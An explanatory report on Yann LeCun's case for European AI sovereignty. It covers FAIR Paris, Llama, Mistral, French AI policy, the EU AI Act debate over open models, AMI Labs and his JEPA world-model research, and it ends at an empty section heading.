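# Yann LeCun on European AI sovereignty, Mistral and the French AI industry

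## How Meta's Paris laboratory led to Llama and Mistral, 2015–2023

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist, born in 1960, whose early work underlies much of modern artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a year in Toronto with neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and joined AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey in 1988. There he developed convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from examples to recognise images. Banks used his system to read cheques, and at one point it read 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025). LeCun has taught at New York University since 2003. In December 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to set up its research laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua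 Bengio.

LeCun argues that France and Europe have the talent to compete in AI, and that they should use openly available models to avoid depending on closed American and Chinese ones. Much of his evidence comes from the branch of FAIR that Facebook opened in Paris in 2015. Researchers there built Llama, the model that made Meta a major developer of open models, and two of them later co-founded Mistral, the best-known French AI company.

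### Open and closed models

Llama and Mistral's models are large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. An LLM is one kind of foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. Training sets billions of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone with the weights, some code and enough computing power can run the model.

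The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its servers, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also comes with whatever an outsider needs to study, change and rebuild the model, including information about its training data.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source (strict sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
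| Run it on your own machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect it | Only its answers | The weights, often not the training data | Weights, code and how the data was put together |
| Adapt it | As far as the owner allows | Yes, within the licence | Yes, including training it again from scratch |
| Keep it if the owner cuts you off | No | Yes, the copy you have | Yes, and you can build a successor |

The bottom row matters most for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use, inspect, adapt and keep running the AI it relies on without another state's or company's permission. Access can be withdrawn, as it was in June 2026, when a US decision suspended foreign users' access to some tools from the American company Anthropic, Maddyness reported. Companies have more everyday reasons to want the weights. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) gives the example of a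 law firm that can train its own version of an open model and own the result. Still, a downloaded copy needs chips and engineers to run it, and it won't improve unless somebody keeps developing it.

LeCun and Meta often call open-weight models "open source". With Llama 2, Meta released weights and code but no training data, and it restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, accused Meta in October 2024 of "polluting" it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Goldman that nobody owns "these two English words". A government worried about losing access can run, adapt and keep Llama 2, so the dispute matters less to it than to anyone who wants to know what data the model was trained on, or to build the next one without Meta.

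### A laboratory in Paris

LeCun set three conditions for taking the Facebook job, according to Heikkilä's Financial Times interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. He would keep his post at New York University, he would not move to California, and the laboratory would make its results public. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, agreed to all three.

FAIR Paris opened on 2 June 2015 as the laboratory's first branch outside the United States. It started with six researchers, and Facebook planned to have twelve there within the year, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook opens AI research lab in Paris, first outside US* (2015). LeCun ran it from New York. Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) says, in its own words rather than his, that he pushed the company to open it. In a press interview at the time, reposted by FOSSASIA (2015), LeCun said Facebook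 chose Paris because it wanted "to take advantage of the pool of talent in Europe". French universities and engineering schools had trained these people before Facebook hired any of them, which supports LeCun's view of France but limits how much credit the laboratory can take.

Facebook promised to "work openly with and invest in" French and European research. The announcement, quoted in City A.M.'s *Facebook AI research*, mentions an agreement with Inria, the French national institute for computer science, to take on joint students and postdoctoral researchers. FAIR Paris ran partly like a university department. Its researchers published papers and gave away software, datasets and models. Many of its younger members were doctoral students under CIFRE, a French scheme dating from 1981. A CIFRE student spends most of the week at a company, has one supervisor there and another at a university,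 and brings the company a state subsidy.

LeCun explained what he thought this did for France in VivaTech's *Fireside Conversation with Yann LeCun* (2019), a public discussion in Paris with Antoine Petit, head of the national research organisation CNRS. Facebook then had 20 CIFRE students, and the first graduates were going to universities, Google, French companies and startups. "I think it helps a lot in building the local ecosystem," LeCun said. He said that researchers in France "are very badly paid" and that, apart from a very small number of firms, French industry did essentially no long-term research in information technology. Petit agreed about the pay, saying that a recruit who had already held one or two postdoctoral posts started on less than 3,000 euros gross a month. LeCun added that he would have liked to stay in France after his doctorate but had found no research opportunity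 that allowed it.

This is an awkward argument for European sovereignty because LeCun was describing a country that trained excellent scientists but needed two American companies, Facebook and Google, to give them a reason to stay.

### Llama and the argument over releasing it

LeCun stopped leading FAIR in 2018 to concentrate on his own research, and he did not build Llama. In a post of 27 November 2025, which Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025) paraphrases, he attributed the first Llama to about a dozen people at FAIR Paris and the later versions to GenAI, a separate product group at Meta. He said his own contribution was to push for the open release of Llama 2.

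Meta released the first Llama cautiously in February 2023, giving the weights only to researchers who applied and offering no commercial licence. Three months earlier, FAIR had released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, and had withdrawn it after three days of criticism for inventing research papers and producing offensive answers. Asked on X why Llama was restricted, LeCun answered that after the last release "people threw vitriol at our face". The full model leaked onto public forums within weeks.

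After the leak, developers wrote to LeCun, Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, asking for a proper release, and Meta's leaders began to debate the question in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, wanted Llama 2 to be open because outside developers would improve it faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Other executives asked how Meta would charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if someone used the model for hacking. Meta's lawyers had been uneasy since the first Llama, according to GZERO Media. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that open release could draw the attention of regulators, two people familiar with her concerns told The New York Times (2023). In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the potential for fraud and malware.

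LeCun has described Zuckerberg's decision to open-source Llama 2 more than once. In Goldman's article, he quotes Zuckerberg as ending the debate with "Okay, we're just going to do it." French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that at the VivaTech conference in June 2026, LeCun quoted him as saying "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how," and named Bosworth as an ally. The wording differs, but both accounts include weekly debates and a final decision by Zuckerberg. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran GenAI, also recalled Zuckerberg consulting people on every side. In a post from autumn 2023, LeCun gave his own advocacy a smaller role, writing that a "groundswell of interest for Llama-1" and for FAIR's earlier open software had convinced Meta's leaders that the benefits outweighed the risks.

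Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use. By then half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left the company, going by the departure dates in Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*.

### Mistral

Two of those who had left, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch in 2023. Fortune (2025) dates the founding to April, while École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) dates it to February. Mensch and Lample had entered Polytechnique, the engineering school, in the same year, and Lacroix had studied at the École Normale Supérieure. Mensch came from Google's DeepMind laboratory and had no part in the Llama paper, although some reports list all three founders as Llama authors.

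Mistral raised 105 million euros in its first round, in June 2023, before it had a product. A larger round in December took the year's total to almost 500 million. Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September with 7 billion parameters. The company reported that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark it tested. Mistral published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not limit use by large companies as Meta's licence does. It did not release the training data, so the model was open-weight but not strictly open-source.

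Mixtral 8x7B followed in December. Each layer contains eight blocks, and a small router picks two of them for each piece of text, so the model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows new models closely, judged that it compared extremely well with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. He also notes that Mistral offers some models only through its own service. Customers who use those models depend on a French company, but otherwise their position is the same as with any closed model.

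### What LeCun said about Mistral at the time

LeCun's few recorded statements on Mistral from these years are short posts on X. Collections on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, preserve some of them without dates, so the months below come from the events around each post.

- October or November 2023, replying to Mensch: "Open source platforms *increase* safety and security."
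- November 2023, summarising Mistral's position on the EU's AI Act: "regulate products, don't regulate technology."
- Late November 2023, on a search company's new products: "Leveraging open source LLMs Mistral-7B and Llama2-70B."
- December 2023, recommending an "Excellent NYT article about parisian AI unicorn Mistral" (a unicorn is a private company worth over a billion dollars).
- January 2024, above a post that marvelled at a few "french guys" beating the billions spent on Anthropic: "Brains beat brawn."
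- January 2024, on the French medical software company Nabla, which had moved from ChatGPT to "open source LLMs (Llama and/or Mistral)": "a perfect example" of why he expected open platforms to win.

Most of these posts are about openness, with Mistral as an example. LeCun was working for Meta, a competitor of Mistral that also supported openness. Only the brief remark "Brains beat brawn" comes close to the claim that European talent can make up for American money. None of the posts deals with Mistral's finances, or with whether France should treat it as a national champion, a company that the state backs with money, contracts or rules so that it can compete abroad.

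### Did the talent stay?

The best numbers on the Paris laboratory come from Asterès' *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025). Asterès, a Paris consultancy, used LinkedIn and ResearchGate to find the current jobs of 123 people who had passed through FAIR Paris since 2015 (59 researchers or engineers and 64 doctoral students). Meta paid for the study, but Asterès states that it kept full independence.

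According to the study's summary, 93% of those who left FAIR Paris remain in Paris, but the body of the study does not support that wording. The 93% covers everyone except students still writing their theses, and it counts people based anywhere in France. About two thirds of that group still worked for Meta. Of the roughly 35 people who had moved to other employers, 90% were still in France, so three or four had left the country.

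Of 32 leavers whose jobs Asterès analysed, nine were at Mistral, six at Google DeepMind in Paris, three in French public research and three at Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris. According to the French edition of the study, Lample, Lacroix and Mistral's first employee had all been doctoral students at FAIR Paris before they became researchers there. LeCun had described a similar pattern in 2019. Asterès acknowledges that it cannot show that time at FAIR caused anyone's later success, and it has no comparison group of similar French graduates who never worked for Facebook.

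Llama's authors left Meta at a much higher rate than the laboratory's staff as a whole. Asterès found 85% of FAIR Paris's researchers and engineers still at Meta in 2025, but by May of that year 11 of the 14 Llama authors had gone. Business Insider traced five to Mistral and one to Kyutai. The other five went to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Cohere, all of them North American-owned. Meta plainly failed to keep its people, but the result was better for France because the departures led to Mistral's creation. Even so, nearly half of those who left joined foreign companies.

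Mistral soon needed more people than one laboratory could supply. Sifted's *‘There’s a war for the top 1%’* (2024) examined 50 researchers and engineers who had joined Mistral over the previous year and found that eight came from Meta and six from Google and DeepMind. The American companies were also recruiting from French firms. One scientist at a French AI firm told Sifted that Meta's Llama team had approached them twice in recent months, and estimated that taking a job there would have doubled their salary.

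Meta funded the laboratory and also set its priorities. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the part of the company that builds its apps. By 2025 former employees were telling Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as commercial teams took precedence, and in October of that year Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. French universities had trained many of the people in the Paris laboratory, and the French state had helped pay for its doctoral students, but a company in California made the decisions about its future.

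## French AI strategy and the dispute over regulating open models, 2023–2025

In September 2023, the month Mistral released its first model, the French government sought expert advice on how the country should respond to generative AI. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee on 19 September and gave it six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy, which dated from 2018. Her office, the Hôtel de Matignon, wrote in the press release *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023) that the battle for sovereignty depended on mastering these algorithms.

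The committee's co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École Normale Supérieure. The 13 other members included LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Arthur Mensch of Mistral; and Joëlle Barral, a scientific director at Google. Public researchers, a law professor and a trade unionist also sat on the committee. The prime minister's office introduced another member, Cédric O, as a consultant and former secretary of state for digital affairs. He also advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

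The committee, soon renamed the Artificial Intelligence Commission, met every week, heard about 600 experts and other interested parties, and gave its report to President Emmanuel Macron in March 2024. LeCun was one of its 15 members. The commission's official English summary, *Our AI* (2024), describes the 25 recommendations as "a majority consensus", so his membership does not show that he agreed with any particular one.

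### What the commission proposed

The commission wanted the state to spend 5 billion euros a year on AI for five years, about 0.3% of all public spending. Until then France had committed about 3 billion over eight years, according to Bouverot's testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Average annual spending would have risen about thirteenfold.

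The commission also proposed a 10-billion-euro "France & AI" fund to invest in AI companies and help older firms adopt the technology. Aghion told the hearing that 3 billion would be public and 7 billion private. He said most of the private money would have to come from large companies, because France lacks the pension funds that finance young companies in the United States. For the longer term, the commission wanted tax rules that would steer household savings, such as life insurance, towards innovation.

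Developers also needed computing power, and the commission did not think public supercomputers could supply enough. It suggested that European countries order private capacity together. It also proposed that France attract private computing centres by simplifying procedures and guaranteeing them users, and give a tax credit to companies that trained models in French centres.

The commission proposed doubling the resources for AI in public research, raising researchers' salaries and removing administrative obstacles. Bouverot told parliament that these measures were meant to stop talent leaving, especially for large American companies. Aghion said that some of the leading people in AI, including LeCun, were French, but that for now they often went to work elsewhere. LeCun had made a similar complaint about French research pay in 2019.

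The commission argued that relying only on systems from other continents would deepen France's dependence, but that self-sufficiency was "an illusion". It wanted France to use good systems "wherever they come from" while creating the conditions for a European supply, and to concentrate its money on parts of the industry where it could gain an advantage, such as models and hardware that consume less energy.

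Open models helped with both aims. The commission recommended supporting "an open ecosystem of AI developers", mainly because a few American companies dominated the market. One of them held 80% of the world market in graphics processor design, and three took 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud services. At the hearing, Aghion said open source would let outsiders check models for faults and let users adapt them to their own languages. He said it would also make it cheaper for new companies to enter the market and save energy, because fewer developers would train a foundation model from scratch.

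LeCun has made several of these arguments. But the commission also thought openness needed public oversight. It called for a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards for AI systems, and for France to develop its own capacity to inspect and evaluate models.

### What the government took up

The commission had asked for a new strategy by mid-2024. The government announced one in February 2025, around the time of the international AI Action Summit that France hosted in Paris. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025), the government's plan, follows several of the commission's themes: attracting computing centres, training and keeping talent, using AI in public services, and teaching the population to use it.

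The government went furthest on computing centres, mostly with private money. Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in France, according to a record of proceedings in the Assemblée nationale. That fits the commission's advice to seek private computing power, but the figure counts investors' promises, and a computing centre in France does not by itself give the country control of the models that run there.

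Public spending stayed far below what the commission had wanted. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state had budgeted 1.1 billion euros for 2023–2025, a third less than it had first announced. By the end of June 2025 it had spent 35% of that. The auditors attributed the low spending to slow starts, and some of the budget changes to pressure on public finances.

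They also found progress. At the beginning of 2023 France had one developer of generative models, and within months it had about ten, working in different fields. The number of French AI startups had doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000. The state had done much less to help ordinary companies use AI or to adapt schools and universities to it, although the main purpose of this phase had been to spread AI through the economy.

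A 2026 report by the French Sénat puts the cost of the national strategy at 2.4 billion euros, which matches the auditors' figures for its first two phases. The government announced another 655 million in June 2026, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Valentin, 2026), a parliamentary question from an opposition deputy, who also complained that the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant for eight months. These sums come to about 3 billion euros since 2018, excluding some public investment in AI, compared with the 25 billion over five years that the commission had wanted.

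### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems, accused the commission of conflicts of interest. Meta, Google and Mistral all develop foundation models and stood to gain or lose from the commission's advice, and each had an employee or founder on it. Mistral had a second connection through Cédric O, who owned shares in the company.

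Pause IA also pointed to a letter that LeCun and Mensch had signed in November 2023, while the commission was at work. The signatories warned President Joe Biden that an executive order he had just issued could restrict open-source AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the US government. Partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the letter, and the following month the firm led Mistral's second funding round.

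The commission wrote that its members served "in a personal capacity" for their expertise, and that it reached its conclusions independently of the executive and legislative powers. This addresses pressure from the government but not pressure from an employer, which was Pause IA's concern.

Some recommendations look convenient for members. A fund for French AI companies could help Mistral, and legal certainty for open models would help both Mistral and Meta. Others went against members' interests. For example, the commission wanted tougher competition policy against the big cloud companies, including Google. The letter shows that two members were already campaigning on a question the commission had to consider, but not that they changed the result. LeCun had also argued for open research long before he had any role in French policy. Still, the government could have listed Cédric O's connection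 with Mistral next to his name in the press release.

### The fight over the AI Act

The same disagreement was under way in Brussels. The European Commission had drafted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to regulate systems according to their use, so a system that screens job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. Foundation models were hard to classify this way because one model can do both jobs. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted to place duties on the developers of foundation models, and by the autumn negotiators were discussing extra rules for the most powerful ones.

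France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that Euractiv (2023) obtained in November. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them, and publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model is and how it works. The three governments wrote that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to a Reuters report quoted by TechInformed. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had pressed their governments for lighter rules. Critics replied that a code without outside checks or penalties would not be mandatory in practice. A group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

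LeCun sided with the three governments, and his November post about regulating products rather than technology is almost a summary of their paper. On 8 November he called the benefits of open-source platforms for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity "overwhelming", in a statement collected in Improve the News' *Yann LeCun*. He had also signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which the software foundation Mozilla published on 31 October. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

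LeCun thinks governments should regulate applications and leave research and development alone. A company that sells software for reading medical scans should have to prove that the software is safe, whichever model it uses, but a laboratory should not need permission to train and publish a general model. This approach is practical because regulators already know how to test medical devices and cars, while nobody can list every future use of a general model. A small laboratory also may not be able to afford the lawyers it would need to get permission.

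But some problems begin in the model. If a foundation model has a serious flaw, thousands of companies may build products on it without being able to find or fix the flaw. A criminal who downloads a model to write malicious software has no product for a regulator to inspect, and can be prosecuted under existing law only after being caught.

EU negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 and adopted the law in 2024. It keeps binding rules for what it calls general-purpose AI models, roughly the same thing as foundation models, and exempts some open ones from part of them:

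| Duty | Open model | Closed model | Any model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documents for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report incidents | No | No | Yes |

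The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mistral's early open models were well below that threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Meta. A model of that size would not be exempt from any of the requirements in the table, even if it were open.

The exemption also depends on the licence. Developers must publish the weights and let others use, change and redistribute the model freely. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. This excludes Llama 2's licence but not the licence for Mistral's first model, so the dispute over what counts as "open source" has legal consequences in Europe.

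LeCun got part of what he wanted. The Act excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and it places relatively light obligations on smaller open models. France, Germany and Italy got codes of practice that developers can use to show compliance, but developers who breach their obligations can be fined. The Act also regulates the technology itself once a model is large enough, which LeCun had opposed.

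### From the Security Council to DeepSeek

In December 2024 LeCun argued for open-source AI at the UN Security Council. In another UN address 18 months later, which appears in full in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said his earlier message had been "very similar" but "didn't go very far back then". He argued that people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants, that every assistant has biases, and that a few American and Chinese companies should not control them all. Most countries cannot build a good large language model alone, but they can adapt an open one. He had also been trying to persuade Meta's leaders to help countries train a shared model, an idea that later became Project Tapestry.

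In January 2025, LeCun's complaint about Europe was mainly about money. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, carried in The News' *Meta guru urges Europe to gamble more on AI*, he said Europe was "not at all behind in terms of talent". He said it invested too little because it feared financial risk and lacked retirement funds like those in the United States, the same gap Aghion had described to parliament. He added that premature rules on risks that "do not exist" were killing innovation, though he did not name a law. If the shortage of capital is as serious as he and the commission believed, relaxing the AI Act would leave much of Europe's problem unsolved.

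That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose performance startled the industry. The French prime minister opened the government's AI plan by calling the model a Chinese meteorite. At the Paris summit a few weeks later, LeCun said that "governments should support open source AI" (Heise, *Meta's head of AI*). The message suited a host country that needed encouragement. Walt (2025), in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, wrote of Europe's also-ran status in the AI race.

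LeCun took DeepSeek's success as evidence that open models were overtaking closed ones, and during 2025 he advised Europe to keep models like DeepSeek's legal. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argued in its paper *DeepSeek* that R1's privacy policy clearly breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that features of DeepSeek's models probably conflicted with the AI Act.

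The privacy objection is much stronger against DeepSeek's app than against its weights. The app sends users' questions to the company, while a hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own machines need not send anything to China. Europe could restrict the app and still allow the download. This would not settle questions about how DeepSeek collected its training data, or remove any bias or security flaw its developers had left in the model.

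### Are open models dangerous?

One argument against releasing the weights of a powerful model is that the developer cannot take them back. If the owner of a closed model discovers that people are using it to plan attacks, it can close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, copies remain on other people's computers whatever the developer does. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a submission on EU policy by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that removing safeguards takes "minimal effort" and that thousands of models without them are already in circulation.

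Mistakes in open models are harder to correct after release than mistakes in ordinary open-source software. When programmers find a security hole in an open program, they publish a fix, which users want to install. But a criminal who wants a model's dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old version. One mistaken release could therefore do lasting harm, and a government that waits for proof of danger may get it after the weights have spread.

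Open models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by about half a year, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Defenders with early access to a closed model therefore have some months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something comparable. That time is useful, but short for a hospital or town council running old software.

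LeCun's side can also draw an argument from the same figure. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Chinese models dominate open releases and that Mistral does not compete at the frontier. If Europe banned its own companies from publishing weights, attackers could still download stronger Chinese models, and Europe would lose models it could inspect and control. A European ban would reduce the danger only if it covered models at least as capable as those already available, or if other countries joined it.

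LeCun mostly argues that the danger is small. In his UN speech of June 2026, he said that fears about cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons were "very widely overstated" and that limiting access would be far more dangerous for democracy and culture. He compared it to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. He expanded on the comparison that month at the VivaTech conference in Paris, according to French Tech Journal. He said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, yet it brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment, and that language models likewise spread existing knowledge. On security, he said that people had dealt with the spam and scams that email brought.

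TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes LeCun's response to the US decision on Anthropic's models: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

The comparison works well for a model that answers questions, but badly for one that acts. If a fact is already in libraries, hiding a model that repeats it protects little and gives power to whoever controls access. But someone who reads a book about breaking into computers still has to learn how to do it, while a capable model can write the attack program and run it. LeCun allowed for this in his UN speech, where he said that language models are smart in two areas, coding and mathematics, and can invent new things there "a little bit" because a computer can check the answers. Hacking, one of the two dangers he dismissed, fits this exception because it is largely coding and an attacker can check whether an attack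 worked.

His spam example has another weakness. Email companies controlled spam largely by filtering messages on their own servers, but no company filters a criminal's use of a model that runs on the criminal's own computer. Defenders can use open models too, and the French commission thought that an open ecosystem would help produce countermeasures. Whether defenders keep up with attackers depends on how fast organisations repair their systems, which LeCun's historical argument cannot establish.

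LeCun also questions the motives of those who warn about open models. At VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". But in *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), Anthropic argued that rules should depend on measured risk and should neither favour nor disfavour open weights as such. It said that if tests showed that open weights created special risks, for instance because anyone can retrain them, developers should have to address those risks.

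That could become a ban in practice for the strongest models, even though it does not call for one. A closed developer can meet a safety rule by monitoring how customers use its model and stopping them when necessary, but an open developer has to take every precaution before release. If no available safeguard survives retraining, the only way to comply may be to keep the weights private.

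## LeCun's two proposals: world models and a jointly trained open model, 2025–2026

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and has since made two proposals for countries that trail the United States and China in AI. The first is that Europe can lead in world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. The second is that many countries should train one open LLM together without handing over their data.

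At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, LeCun explained why he had left Meta (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). Zuckerberg had supported his work on world models, but in 2025 Meta's AI organisation turned to catching up on LLMs, under people who believed that larger ones would lead to human-level AI. The bigger problem was that LeCun saw the main uses of world models in factories, power plants and drug manufacturing, and Meta does not sell to such customers. Meta planned to partner with his new company but not to invest in it, according to Smith's *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (2025).

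### AMI Labs

LeCun is executive chairman of the new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which is headquartered in Paris. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, founder of Nabla, the medical software company LeCun had praised in 2024 for switching to open models. At a Paris conference in December 2025, LeCun said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models" and that this kind of work had to happen elsewhere, Sifted reported.

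AMI Labs had hoped to raise 500 million euros. In March 2026 it announced in *Official launch* (2026) that it had raised $1.03 billion, about 890 million euros. Its backers include Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, Jeff Bezos's investment company, Nvidia, Samsung and Temasek of Singapore. LeCun put the split at roughly 40% European, 33% American and 27% Asian. The company also has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore, but none on the US west coast or in China, which he called deliberate "for now".

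A year earlier, LeCun had complained that Europe invested too little in AI. His own fundraising success is weak evidence that this has changed, since most of the backing came from outside Europe and few other founders have a Turing Award to help them attract investors.

AMI Labs has promised to be open about part of its work. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) cited reports that the company would publish papers, open-source some of its technology and release its first models "quickly". LeCun also told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that it would share selected research advances with industrial partners (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*). By September, Michael Rabbat, its head of world models, would say only that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026),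 a summary of a TechCrunch report. If AMI Labs keeps its models closed, European manufacturers will depend on it as they would on any other owner of a closed model.

### How JEPA works

LeCun's design for a world model is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It works roughly like this:

1. An encoder turns an observation, such as a few seconds of video, into a list of numbers called an embedding.
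2. A predictor takes the embedding, and often a possible action, and predicts the embedding of what will happen next.
3. During training, the encoder also processes what actually happened next. The training program adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to that result.
4. To plan, the system runs several possible actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

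Suppose a camera in a car films a road lined with trees. A model that generates video has to produce every leaf in the next frame, but nobody can predict how each leaf will move in the wind, so the model generates plausible movement. A JEPA only has to predict the embedding of the next frame. Encoding the randomly moving leaves would make that embedding harder to predict, so training pushes the encoder to omit them and keep the road and the other cars.

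If the encoder gives every scene the same embedding, the model can predict perfectly without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by adding a second term to the training objective that forces the embeddings to vary. A harder problem is that some details are difficult to predict but still important. For example, an encoder used to monitor a power plant could discard a hairline crack in a pipe along with the visual noise.

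LeCun said at RAISE that his V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in video, though this is still some way short of what running a factory would require. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from researchers close to LeCun showed that current models are brittle.

### A child's four years of video

LeCun often compares the data available to LLMs with what a child sees. He says that the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that about as much data reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life.

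The text figure is reasonable. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two large open-weight models from 2024, were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At about four bytes each, that is 6 to 7 × 10¹³ bytes. If a child is awake 11 hours a day, four years contain about 16,000 waking hours, or 58 million seconds, so the eyes would have to deliver about 1.7 million bytes a second.

But bytes of video and text are hard to compare. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns very little, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of work into a few thousand. Children also learn by moving things and seeing what happens, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. The comparison does show that developers who run short of text have an enormous supply of other data, but it gives no reason to think that JEPA is the best way to use it.

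### The October 2026 paper

Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) is the most detailed recent evidence from LeCun's side. Both researchers work with AMI Labs and a university. The paper starts from an earlier observation that image models and text models organise the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach and a caption describing it end up with similar neighbours in their respective models.

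They prove that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, like two maps of a city with north pointing in different directions. The main condition is that each pair of examples that training treats as equivalent should be two observations of the same scene, such as two people's captions for one photograph. Two altered copies of a single caption work less well because they also share its wording. Balestriero and LeCun argue that an LLM has a similar handicap because it learns to connect the beginning of a document with its continuation.

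To test this, they trained small text models on the texts attached to 940 million web images. They then took 1,024 captioned images and found each one's ten nearest neighbours, once using the text model and once using DINOv2, a separate image model. The score is the share of neighbours that match, which would be about 1% by chance.

| Text model | Parameters | Matching neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts about one image | 109 million | 18.4% |
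| JEPA, altered copies of one text | 109 million | 8.8% |
| Next-word prediction, same texts | 109 million | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 15.4% |

The best JEPA beat a language model about 660 times its size. Another JEPA, the same size as the first, scored 10.9% after training on 21.6 million samples. Next-word prediction needed 900 million samples, 42 times as many, to reach about the same score.

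Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, quotes an AI influencer as saying "Yann LeCun was right." The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it measured agreement with an image model, and a text encoder that scores well on this measure cannot write a program or answer a question. The large language models in the comparison were also about two years old.

The JEPA also benefited from an AI captioner, which looked at each image and wrote two of its three texts. In a smaller test without any captioner, the score fell from 10.7% to 6.0%. The captions weaken the comparison with Llama and Qwen, but they don't affect the comparison between the three small models, which all used the same texts. One further training run, with a different setting, reached only 12.1%. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the learned predictor, often guided by an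 action, that a world model uses. The paper is good evidence that the choice of training pairs matters, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a JEPA can plan.

### Are LLMs a dead end?

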